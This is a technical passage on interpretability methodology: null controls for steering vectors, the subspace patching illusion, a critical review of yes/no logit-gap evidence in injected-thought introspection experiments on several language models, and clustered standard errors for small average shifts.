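Raj had 20 directions of each kind, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value for any one combination is 1/21. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values normally falls between the two largest, which means that a vector can exceed it with one null direction still ahead. Raj therefore treats these comparisons as descriptive. Taken together, they are more convincing than any one of them. If the steering vectors were no different from random ones, we would expect roughly 5 to 10 of the 109 to pass by luck, and 105 did. (The combinations are not independent, since many reuse the same vector at another strength, but that can hardly explain such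 a difference.)

Adding items doesn't lower the floor. A confidence interval over items, covered in a later section, shows how much the result might change with other questions, while the null distribution shows how unusual the vector is compared with other vectors.

### Matching disruption instead of length

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers may be highly sensitive to one direction and barely sensitive to another. A random vector that hardly affects the model is therefore a weak control for a steering vector with broad effects.

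The remedy is to match the vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts. Luo and colleagues measured this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. They compared the model's output probabilities with and without each vector on a set of neutral prompts, and adjusted the vector's strength until the average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not use the test questions to choose the strength.

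For a vector $v$ added at a small strength $c$, the divergence $\kappa$ and the shift $\Delta s$ in a score such as the logit gap are approximately

$$\kappa \approx \frac{c^2}{2}\,(v^\top F v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta s \approx c\,(q^\top v)$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction, and $q$ is the gradient of the score, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one vector as for another of the same length, the second needs twice the strength to cause the same disruption. Solving the first formula for $c$ and putting the result into the second gives $\Delta s \approx q^\top v\,\sqrt{2\kappa/(v^\top F v)}$. Once $\kappa$ is fixed, the shift therefore depends on how well the vector lines up with $q$, relative to how much it disturbs the output in general.

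This control rules out the explanation that the steering vector moved the gap only because it disrupted the model more. Raj matched the directions for disruption using 48 prompts about the other behaviors. The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the disruption-matched directions in 92 of the 109 combinations, compared with 105 when the directions were matched for length alone. The drop suggests that some of the length-matched random vectors had disrupted the model too little. Raj could match 94.7% of the control directions overall, but only 82% for Mistral 7B, one of the four models.

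The match holds only for the prompts used to make it. A vector could barely change the model's outputs on neutral prompts and still disturb them on every yes/no question, so prompts in the same format as the test questions are the better choice.

### Main activation directions and shuffled labels

A random direction has little in common with the activations a model normally produces. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and much less along most others, and perhaps any push along those few would move the gap. To test this, Luo and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the eight-dimensional subspace in which the activations vary most, then drew random directions from within it.

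Their third control rebuilds the steering vector with shuffled labels. Contrastive activation addition computes a difference $d_i$ for each pair of answers and averages the differences. For the control, the researcher flips the sign of each $d_i$ at random before averaging, which is equivalent to choosing at random which answer in each pair to label sycophantic. The prompts, activations and procedure stay the same. This is meant to rule out the possibility that any vector built from these pairs would have worked, whatever the labels.

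Luo and colleagues matched all three kinds of control for disruption and compared their shifts with the steering vector's mean shift of 4.23 nats over 128 items. Cosine similarity measures how closely a direction aligns with the steering vector, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

| Null directions | 95th percentile of the shift | Shifts of 4.23 or more | Corrected p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
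|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The steering vector passed the first two comparisons at the 0.01 threshold and failed the third. It may have failed partly because some of the shuffled vectors were nearly the same as the steering vector, rather than because the labels hardly mattered. The last column shows that a quarter of the shuffled vectors pointed largely the same way as the steering vector, and the four with the largest effects had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93.

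An extreme case shows why. Suppose every pair has exactly the same difference $d$. After random sign flips, the average is some small multiple of $d$, positive or negative. Once the researcher rescales it to the required strength, the "control" is either the steering vector or its exact opposite. Real pairs are less uniform, and Luo and colleagues derive an estimate of how far the cosines will spread around zero:

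$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

Here $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is the typical share of a pair's difference that lies along the steering direction. In this experiment $A$ was 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58, against 0.014 for random directions. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't help.

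Luo and colleagues don't withdraw the failed result. The p-value is still valid if either answer in a pair could equally well have carried either label when the labels have no real effect. But because of the overlap, a failure no longer shows that vectors unrelated to the concept work as well, and a pass is more impressive than it would be against unrelated vectors. Raj's shuffled vectors were made the same way, and the overlap probably helps to explain why the steering vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile in only 79 of 109 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in 17 of 32.

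Beating random directions supports the claim that direction matters, but not the claim that the researcher has found the one direction that represents the concept. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 null directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. Many quite different directions would therefore have passed the random control too. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model.

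When an intervention fails a comparison, we also need evidence that the test can be passed. Luo and colleagues set a second condition for the items that responded worst. The intervention failed this condition against all three kinds of control, because at least 7 of the 128 gaps fell by 1.5 nats or more even though the average rose. They later ran the full set of tests on vectors that make a model continue an English text in French, and these vectors passed in both models they tried.

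### When the vector carries the wrong concept

All these controls compare the steering vector with other vectors, but none of them shows what the vector represents. Luo and colleagues built their vector from pairs in which the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector built from such pairs could simply favor "No" and still pass a comparison with random directions.

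They also tested whether the vector makes the model contradict the user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user makes a false claim and one in which the user is right. They then steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score of the correct answer when the user was right. This looks more like a general tendency to contradict the user than a tendency to favor correct answers.

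For yes/no experiments, the vector should be built from pairs in which each answer word is correct half the time. It should then be tested on mirrored questions, where the concept and its rival should produce opposite shifts.

### The subspace patching illusion

Patching seems safer than steering because the patched values come from a real run of the model. But researchers often patch only one direction within a component, hoping to isolate a single feature. For a direction $v$ of length 1, this replaces the activation $a_B$ with

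$$a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

so that the result agrees with run A along $v$ and with run B in every other direction. The combination may be one that the model never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

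We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. This changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has the same effect as replacing the third unit, even though it leaves that unit unchanged. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch carries that difference into the second unit, which never varies in normal operation.

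Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of supplying the missing name. They searched the feed-forward layer in block 8 for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. Earlier work had found that this layer plays no significant part in the task. Using an optimisation method, they found a direction there that reduced the logit gap between the names by 46.7% on average when patched, so a gap of 3.5 would fall to about 1.9.

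The researchers exposed the problem with two further patches. This layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction dropped to 13.5%, although that part can't influence the output by itself. When they patched the whole layer, the gap grew by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the hidden state after the same block reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. The reduction was still 127.5% when they removed the part of that direction that the relevant attention heads can't read, and 123.6% when they patched the entire hidden state.

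The illusion also occurs with facts, so it could mislead someone studying beliefs. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and patching the full layer had a negligible effect on the gap. The layer therefore need not store the Eiffel Tower's location, even though patching one direction in it changed the model's answer.

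Random directions are a poor control for a direction found by optimisation, because a direction chosen to move the gap will easily have a larger effect than directions that nobody optimised. A fairer control runs the same search on a component that can't contain the feature. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect.

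Makelov and colleagues also consider two objections to calling this an illusion. One is that the layer may really contain two directions that carry the information and cancel each other out. In the small network, the sum and the difference of the first two units can be read this way, since they contribute $+x$ and $-x$ to the output. Makelov and colleagues can't strictly rule this out for GPT-2, but they find it implausible because their argument implies that such directions should exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate a feature, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

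The other objection is that the result depends on how we divide up the network. If we rotate the axes of the small network's hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the place of the real one. The objection seems right for the small network, where nothing makes the three units special. For a transformer, Makelov and colleagues reply that attention heads and feed-forward layers have repeatedly turned out to do different jobs, so mixing their activations would give a worse explanation.

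Neither objection justifies the original inference about the model's normal behavior. Even if the two directions are real and cancel, the layer as a whole has almost no effect on the gap until someone patches it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the hidden state that all later layers read, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and confirming any result with evidence other than its effect on the output. For a direction inside a feed-forward layer, the two extra patches are a good start and require only the layer's weights and a few more runs.

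## Case study: yes/no gaps in experiments on injected thoughts

Researchers can also reverse the previous section's controls by keeping the vector the same and changing the question. A dispute over whether language models notice "injected thoughts" has largely been about how to do this. An injected thought is a steering vector for some concept, such as oceans, that a researcher adds to a model's activations before asking whether the model notices anything. Most of the papers measure the answer as a logit gap between "Yes" and "No" or as a probability of "yes", and they disagree about what a rise means.

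### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. Steering with the resulting vector began just before the question and continued throughout the reply.

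A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

Naming the right concept is weaker evidence than it seems. The vector is still active while the model writes, so it raises the probability of words related to its concept. Lindsey agrees that it isn't surprising for a model to talk about the concept once it has claimed to notice something, so the initial "yes" is the result that needs explaining.

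Lindsey considered a mundane explanation for this result, that the vectors might turn "no" into "yes" on any question, either by favoring affirmative answers or by making the model less confident. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking control questions to which the model normally answers "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer "yes" more often.

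### Why unchanged "no" answers are weak controls

This control counts answers, so it can miss a shift that changes none of them. For example, a vector might raise every yes/no gap by 3. A control question's gap would rise from a baseline of −8 to −5, increasing the two-way probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%. A detection question's gap would rise from a baseline of −2 to +1, increasing that probability from 12% to 73%. Someone counting answers would see the model say "yes" to the detection question and still get the control right, although both gaps moved by the same amount.

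We don't know the baseline gaps in Lindsey's experiment. A model that says "yes" 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of giving no false positives in 100 trials. The baseline for the detection question could therefore be as high as −3.5, while the baseline for a question about breathing underwater is probably much lower.

Results from another of Lindsey's prompts show how a moderate shift could go unseen. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. From a baseline log-odds of −8, the same shift would raise the rate of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.1%, a change too small to notice in a few hundred control answers.

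### The same rise on "1+1=3"

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet repeated a simpler version of the experiment on Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter open-weight model, and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. The question was "Do you detect an injected thought?", and the control was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Godet added a vector for all-caps text at the last token of the prompt and tracked the Yes–No gap, which the post calls "belief", as the vector's strength increased.

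The gap rose on both questions and followed a similar pattern across layers. The curves for the two questions had much the same shape, but the detection curve crossed zero first. At a strength of about 6, the Mistral model therefore answered "Yes" to the detection question and "No" to the arithmetic question, which looks like a pass on Lindsey's control even though the gap had risen on both. Random vectors had a similar effect. According to Godet, the yes/no gap averages around zero under arbitrary activations, so a strong enough disturbance will draw a very negative gap towards zero whatever the question.

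The result did not hold equally for every vector. A reader who had tried Lindsey's kind of concept vector on two Gemma 2 models reported in a comment under the post that the detection and control curves were clearly separate for "sandwich" but not for "water". On the larger model, the "bicycle" vector raised both gaps, but the control gap started to rise one step of strength later, and the two gaps were far apart at the strength in between.

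### Removing the vector before the question

Steering that is still active at the answer token can change the "Yes" and "No" logits directly. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* avoids this by steering the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it processes a first message and a fixed reply. The researcher then removes the steering vector, keeps the cached intermediate values, and asks the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come from the cached values.

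With a plain prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.150% to 0.522%. The author then expanded the first message to include the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states. With this longer prompt, the same vector raised "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%. On 16 control questions with the same long document, "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, which the post describes as no significant shift.

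The post reports probabilities, but the percentages for both answers are enough to recover the approximate gaps:

| Question and first message | Probability of "yes" | Baseline gap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, no document | 0.150% to 0.522% | −6.5 | +1.2 |
| Detection, document on introspection | 0.757% to 53.1% | −4.9 | +5.0 |
| Detection, document but wrong location | 3.3% to 22.3% | −3.4 | +2.1 |
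| Detection, meaningless filler text | 0.020% to 4.2% | −8.5 | +5.4 |
| Controls, document on introspection | 0.001% to 0.005% | −11.5 | about +1.6 |

The controls did shift, by somewhere between 1.1 and 2.4 if we allow for the rounding of the printed percentages. The effect on detection with the document is still about three times as large, so a fixed push towards "yes" can't account for it. But the first result in the post, the rise to 0.522% with no document, is no larger than the shift on the controls. (The controls came with the long document, so the comparison is not exact.)

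Measured as a gap, the shift with filler text is at least as large as the shift with the document of the same length, even though the final probability with filler is only 4.2%. The post takes that low probability as a sign that the document's content matters and not just its length. But the document mainly raised the baseline gap, from −8.5 to −4.9, so the same shift was enough to reach a near tie. The final gap of 0.125 is a single bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

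The effect of location is more robust to measuring the shift as a fraction of the baseline gap. When the prompt wrongly told the model that the injection covered only the bracketed text in the reply, the shift fell from 5.0 to 2.1. The baseline was also nearer to zero, so some reduction would be expected if injection simply pulls the gap towards zero. But injection removed the whole gap with the accurate prompt and only 63% of it with the inaccurate one. This is evidence that the answer depends on how the question describes the injection, although it comes from one vector and one pair of prompts.

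### Equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues used measurements from Llama 3.1 8B to argue for a general shift. They injected ten concept vectors at eight layers and five strengths, only on the tokens of one sentence in the prompt, and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence. In the control runs, they kept the injections but asked factual questions whose answer is "no".

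Injecting at the first layer at the highest strength had the largest effect, raising the gap by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the controls. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their difference averaged −0.01.

At that same setting, the paper gives a baseline-adjusted detection accuracy of 97.3%, but on average the model still favors "no". The injection raises the gap by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, which increases the two-way probability of "yes" from 1.9% to 32%. The adjusted measure subtracts the baseline before looking at the sign, so it counts any rise in the gap as a detection. The 97.3% therefore describes how consistently the injection raised the gap, and a vector that added only 0.01 every time could score just as well.

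For injections from layer 12 onwards, the detection and control shifts both average between −0.3 and −0.4, and oddly, they hardly change between layers 16 and 30. An injection at layer 30 of a 32-layer model can hardly affect later tokens, so this constant offset may reflect a difference between the baseline and injected runs. The two shifts also agree to within a few hundredths at nearly every setting, which is closer than one would expect from questions with different wordings and subjects. An independent rerun of the published code would be worthwhile.

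Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, plot the same comparison and also conclude that yes/no detection is confounded in small models. They add that the confound was absent from Lindsey's large Claude models. Lindsey's controls can't support that claim, because Lindsey counted affirmative answers and did not measure logit gaps. A shift of +3 on the controls could have gone unnoticed in Claude as well.

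### Fourteen models and a pull towards zero

The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. Its introspection score is the shift on the detection question minus the shift on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The mean score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. According to the post, this result largely undermines the claim that models introspect.

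The mean averages over large effects in opposite directions. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. These four scores make the reported interval too narrow for a claim about models in general. Even if the other ten models all had the same score, an interval that treats each model as one observation would extend about 1.06 on either side of the mean. It would be more accurate to report that injection affects the two kinds of question very differently in some models, and that the direction of the difference varies.

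The post proposes that the shifts vary because injection pulls yes/no gaps towards zero. Questions with strongly negative baselines shifted more towards "yes" than those with baselines nearer zero. If so, subtracting the raw control shift from the raw detection shift is misleading. Suppose an injection shrinks every gap by a quarter. A detection question at −4 moves to −3, a shift of +1, and a control at −8 moves to −6, a shift of +2. The introspection score is −1, although both gaps shrank by the same proportion. If the baselines were swapped, the score would be +1, which would look like introspection.

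The post reports a test of the idea using inverted questions, for which the expected answer is reversed. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A general bias towards "yes" should raise the gap on every question, whereas a pull towards zero should lower it on questions the model normally answers with "yes".

Results varied by model. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, injection pushed the inverted factual questions strongly towards "no", as the hypothesis predicts. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question. In Qwen-14B, injection made the model more likely to say that the trial was a control, which is the opposite of what detection would produce. The post's plot of all questions by baseline, instead of by model, showed a clearer pattern in which large gaps of either sign moved towards zero.

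The baseline appears on both axes of a plot like this, because the shift is calculated by subtracting it. If the baselines were noisy, unusually low ones would tend to come with unusually high shifts even without an intervention. The numerical noise measured in earlier sections is far too small to produce this pattern when baselines differ by several nats.

A pull towards zero can weaken a "no" but can't move the gap past zero. In Godet's models the gap did cross zero, so something else must have contributed, whether a bias towards "yes", a random effect of the particular vector, or detection.

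### Comparing questions with matched baselines

We can put the possible effects into one formula. Let $g_0$ be a question's baseline gap, $k$ the fraction by which injection shrinks gaps, $b$ a fixed push towards "yes", and $d$ an extra effect that occurs only on the detection question. The shift is then

$$\Delta g = -k\,g_0 + b + d$$

with $d = 0$ for control questions. If we plot the controls' shifts against their baselines, they should lie on a line with slope $-k$ and intercept $b$. The vertical distance of the detection question from that line is $d$.

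For example, if $k = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$, controls at −8, −6 and −2 shift by 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and the line predicts a shift of 1.5 for a detection question at −4. If the measured shift is 2.7, the extra effect is 1.2. Using only the control at −8 as the baseline would give 0.2, and using only the one at −2 would give 1.7.

The line needs a separate fit for each vector, layer and strength, because all of these can change $k$ and $b$. It also needs controls with baselines above and below the detection question's, because otherwise the prediction assumes that the relation stays linear outside the measured range. With only a few controls, it is simpler to choose ones with baselines close to the detection question's and compare the shifts directly.

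Inverting the detection question rules out a simple bias towards "yes", but it doesn't distinguish real detection from a pull of the gaps towards zero. Suppose the model normally answers "no" to "Did you detect an injected thought?" and "yes" to "Was this a control trial?" Either real detection or a pull towards zero would raise the first gap and lower the second. Estimating the pull requires the inverted factual questions. In the 14-model test, Qwen-235B moved towards "no" on "Was this a control trial?", which could be mistaken for introspection, but it also moved towards "no" on the factual questions.

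### The controls in *Latent Introspection*

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger version of the split-conversation experiment, run by the vgel.me author and three colleagues. It used nine concepts, ten training seeds per vector and 24 prompts on the same Qwen model. Injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% with the document on introspection, and from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document.

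They also used a wider range of control questions:

| Controls | Example | Baseline "yes" | Change after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" | about 0% | under 0.2 points |
| Always yes | "Is the Earth a planet?" | about 100% | under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | about 50% | up to 8.0 points |
| Confusing | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | unreliable | up to 25.8 points |

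The first two rows are weak evidence against a fixed push. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same push would raise a control from 0.001% to only 0.08%, a change well within 0.2 points. But these controls count against a strong pull towards zero. If injection removed nine-tenths of every gap, as it roughly did on the detection question, a control at 0.001% would rise to about 24%.

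A push of 4.4 would raise "yes" from 50% to 99%, but the questions in the third row moved by 8 points at most. So neither a fixed push nor a uniform pull towards zero can be the main cause of the effect on this model. This is a substantial reply to the sceptics, and it depends on having controls at several baselines.

The fourth row weakens it. The correct answer to all four confusing questions is "no", but the model is unsure of this, and in several conditions its answers to them shifted more than its answer to the detection question did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty. With the document on introspection, the answer to the detection question shifted more, by 39.1 points, but the results in the other conditions show that some answers are much easier to shift than others.

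None of these groups has a baseline close to that of the detection question, which starts at 0.8% with the document. The always-no questions start far lower, and the confusing ones probably start higher. The earlier post had removed every control with a baseline above 1%, including the question of whether the model can remember previous conversations. Wanting controls with a clear answer is reasonable, but the filter also removed the questions whose answers were most likely to shift in the same way as the detection question's. The later paper used a version of the memory question as one of its four confusing questions.

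As a control, the researchers also injected random noise of the same length. Over 16 prompts, the noise raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. The exception was one prompt where noise raised "yes" by 10.9 points and the concept vectors raised it by 45.1. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, as the previous section showed.

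The results on what the model detects are weaker evidence of introspection. In one set of prompts, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. Accuracy was similar when they described the intervention truthfully, so the model apparently could not identify the kind of intervention. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked best in most cases, with accuracies of 68% to 84% averaged over injected and uninjected trials. The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer that question from the effect of the concept itself, without representing that anyone had interfered.

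The prompts affected other models differently. The document on introspection raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 70% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75% to 38%. With the document, the Llama model reported an injection in 97% of the trials where there was none.

### Does switching off the steering settle it?

One of the researchers behind the split-conversation experiments objected, in a comment under *Introspection or entropy?*, that the 14-model test leaves steering active while the model answers. The researcher argued that this adds noise to the logits and makes it impossible to tell whether a model names the concept because it has recognised it or because the vector makes that word more likely.

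The second point is right and also applies to Lindsey's experiment. The first is only partly convincing. Hahami and colleagues injected their vector on a sentence before the question, so it was not active at the answer token either, and they still measured a shift of 3.22 on the controls. Removing the vector early stops it from acting directly on the answer, but its effects can still reach the answer through the cached values, and those effects need not be specific to detection.

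The mismatch test in the 14-model post also seems to count against introspection, but its relevance depends on what we mean by detection. The test names a concept in the question, for example by asking whether the model detects an injected thought about oceans. The injected vector is either for oceans or for an unrelated concept such as masquerades. No model showed a statistically significant difference between the two conditions.

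This is good evidence that the yes/no gap in these models did not track the content of the vector, but the models may still have had some information about the injection. A model could detect that something was unusual without detecting what it was, and it might then say "yes" for both oceans and masquerades. That "yes" would be wrong when the injected concept wasn't the one in the question, but it would still depend on the injection.

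### Questions that a general "yes" cannot answer

A better way to avoid the problem is to ask a question whose answer isn't yes or no. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector on one of them and asked which sentence had the injection. They moved the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences the same, so a preference for some number could not raise the average score. At layer 2, the model chose the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

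This was the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, but with 500 predictions for each combination, luck can't explain it. Accuracy depends heavily on the setting. It fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20, and in the fine-tuning paper the same model averaged only 16.8% over a range of layers and strengths. In a second task, picking which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, the model reached 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

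The model therefore uses information about where the injection was. It is less clear whether this amounts to noticing a thought. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. A model that has to name a sentence number may give the number of the sentence that attracts the most attention. A control would keep the injection and ask the model to pick any sentence. If it picked the injected one just as often, the 88% would measure how prominent the sentence had become.

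Training can also improve localisation. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to name the injected sentence, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training on random noise vectors raised it only to 14.9%. This shows that a small model can learn to use information about the injection, but not that models without this training use it when they answer a yes/no question.

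Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their Qwen model which of nine concepts they had injected. The model answered with a digit from a shuffled list, and steering was off, so a tendency to produce the word "death" would not help it choose the digit next to that word. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer, which is zero when the two are unrelated and 3.17 bits when the answers identify the concept perfectly. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits at layer 62 of 64, measured with the logit lens. At that layer, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

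Random disturbance can't produce this pattern, but traces of the injected concept that remain in the cached values can, since they may make the matching item in the list stand out. The model's yes/no detection was also at chance on the prompts with the highest mutual information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", meaning that the answers carry information about the injection. They do not claim that the model monitors its own states.

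### Work on mechanisms, and what remains unresolved

Research on mechanisms in 2026 partly supports both sides. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma3-27B to a circuit in which some features produce a "no" by default and others, which respond to the injection, suppress them. Removing the model's refusal directions, which are associated with declining requests, raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. False positives also rose, from 0% to 7.3%, so part of the gain came from the model answering "no" less often in general, but most of it was specific to trials with an injection.

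A circuit that turns off a default "no" would explain why the yes/no gap can shift more on the detection question than on factual ones, but it need not involve much self-knowledge. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also describe work by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that detection is largely independent of the injected concept, and by Singh and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the text. Both suggest that models detect something unusual in the context without recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that changing the text also changes the activations, so a model that fails to tell the two apart may have the information but mistake its source.

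A rise in the yes/no gap is poor evidence of introspection in small models when steering is active at the answer, because the gap also rises on "1+1=3". For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with steering removed, the evidence for an effect beyond a uniform shift is fairly strong, but it is unclear whether that effect would exceed the shift on equally uncertain questions about other subjects. For the Claude models over which the dispute began, Lindsey's paper reports rates of affirmative answers, so the size of the general shift is unknown.

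The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would remove the vector before asking the question and use several dozen control questions, some with baseline gaps above the detection question's and some below. Some controls should concern the model and the conversation, such as "Did I change the language of my previous message?", because answers to those may be easier to disturb than answers to factual questions about penguins. For each model, the paper would report every question's gap before and after injection, and how far the detection question falls from the controls' line. Anthropic could run the experiment on Claude without publishing any weights.

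## Testing whether a small average shift is real

A shift that is larger than the numerical noise and that no control explains may still depend on which questions the researcher happened to write. Another set of questions on the same subject could give a smaller average shift, or one with the opposite sign. A statistical test estimates how much the average would vary between such sets, and that estimate depends heavily on what the researcher counts as one observation.

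Suppose a researcher tests whether a steering vector makes a model more likely to answer "Yes". She writes 200 items with five wordings each and measures the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" on all 1,000 prompts, with and without the vector. The average shift is 0.08. The shift varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.6, and across wordings of the same item with a standard deviation of 0.5.

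### Pairing each item with itself

The analysis starts by subtracting the baseline gap from the steered gap on the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on one set of questions. The variance of a difference between two averages $A$ and $B$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

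and the covariance is large when items with high gaps before the intervention also have high gaps afterwards. Suppose the items' gaps have a standard deviation of 3 in both conditions. Someone who compared the two averages as if they came from unrelated sets of items would get a 95% confidence interval of −0.51 to 0.67 for the shift. Pairing removes the variation in the baselines and shrinks the interval to between −0.01 and 0.17.

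Using the gap instead of the model's answer also reduces noise. Miller points out that using next-token probabilities removes the randomness of sampling an answer, which cuts the variance by two-thirds in one of his examples. Recording only the top answer also removes that randomness, but it can increase the variance between questions. In a similar example with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples that variance.

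### Items as the unit of analysis

The 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations, because the five wordings of an item share whatever makes that item respond strongly or weakly to the vector. The researcher should therefore average the five shifts within each item and analyse the 200 averages. With $n$ items, $m$ wordings per item, and standard deviations $\sigma_b$ between items and $\sigma_w$ between wordings, the standard error of the mean shift is

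$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}}$$

| Counted as | Variance of one observation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent prompts | $0.6^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.61$ | 0.025 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 200 items | $0.6^2 + 0.5^2/5 = 0.41$ | 0.045 | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The first row gives a p-value of about 0.001 and the second about 0.08, from the same data. The correct standard error is 1.8 times the naive one.

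Ratios like this are common in real tests. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading test the ratio was only 1.10, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

If the number of wordings differs between items, Miller's clustered formula gives the standard error. It adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each item, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. Related items, such as 20 facts about Paris or a statement and its negation, should be grouped into one cluster if their results depend on each other.

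Adding items narrows the interval far more than adding wordings. Ten wordings for each of the 200 items would leave the interval at about −0.01 to 0.17, whereas 400 items with five wordings each would narrow it to 0.02 to 0.14. Extra wordings are still useful because they show whether the effect depends on phrasing.

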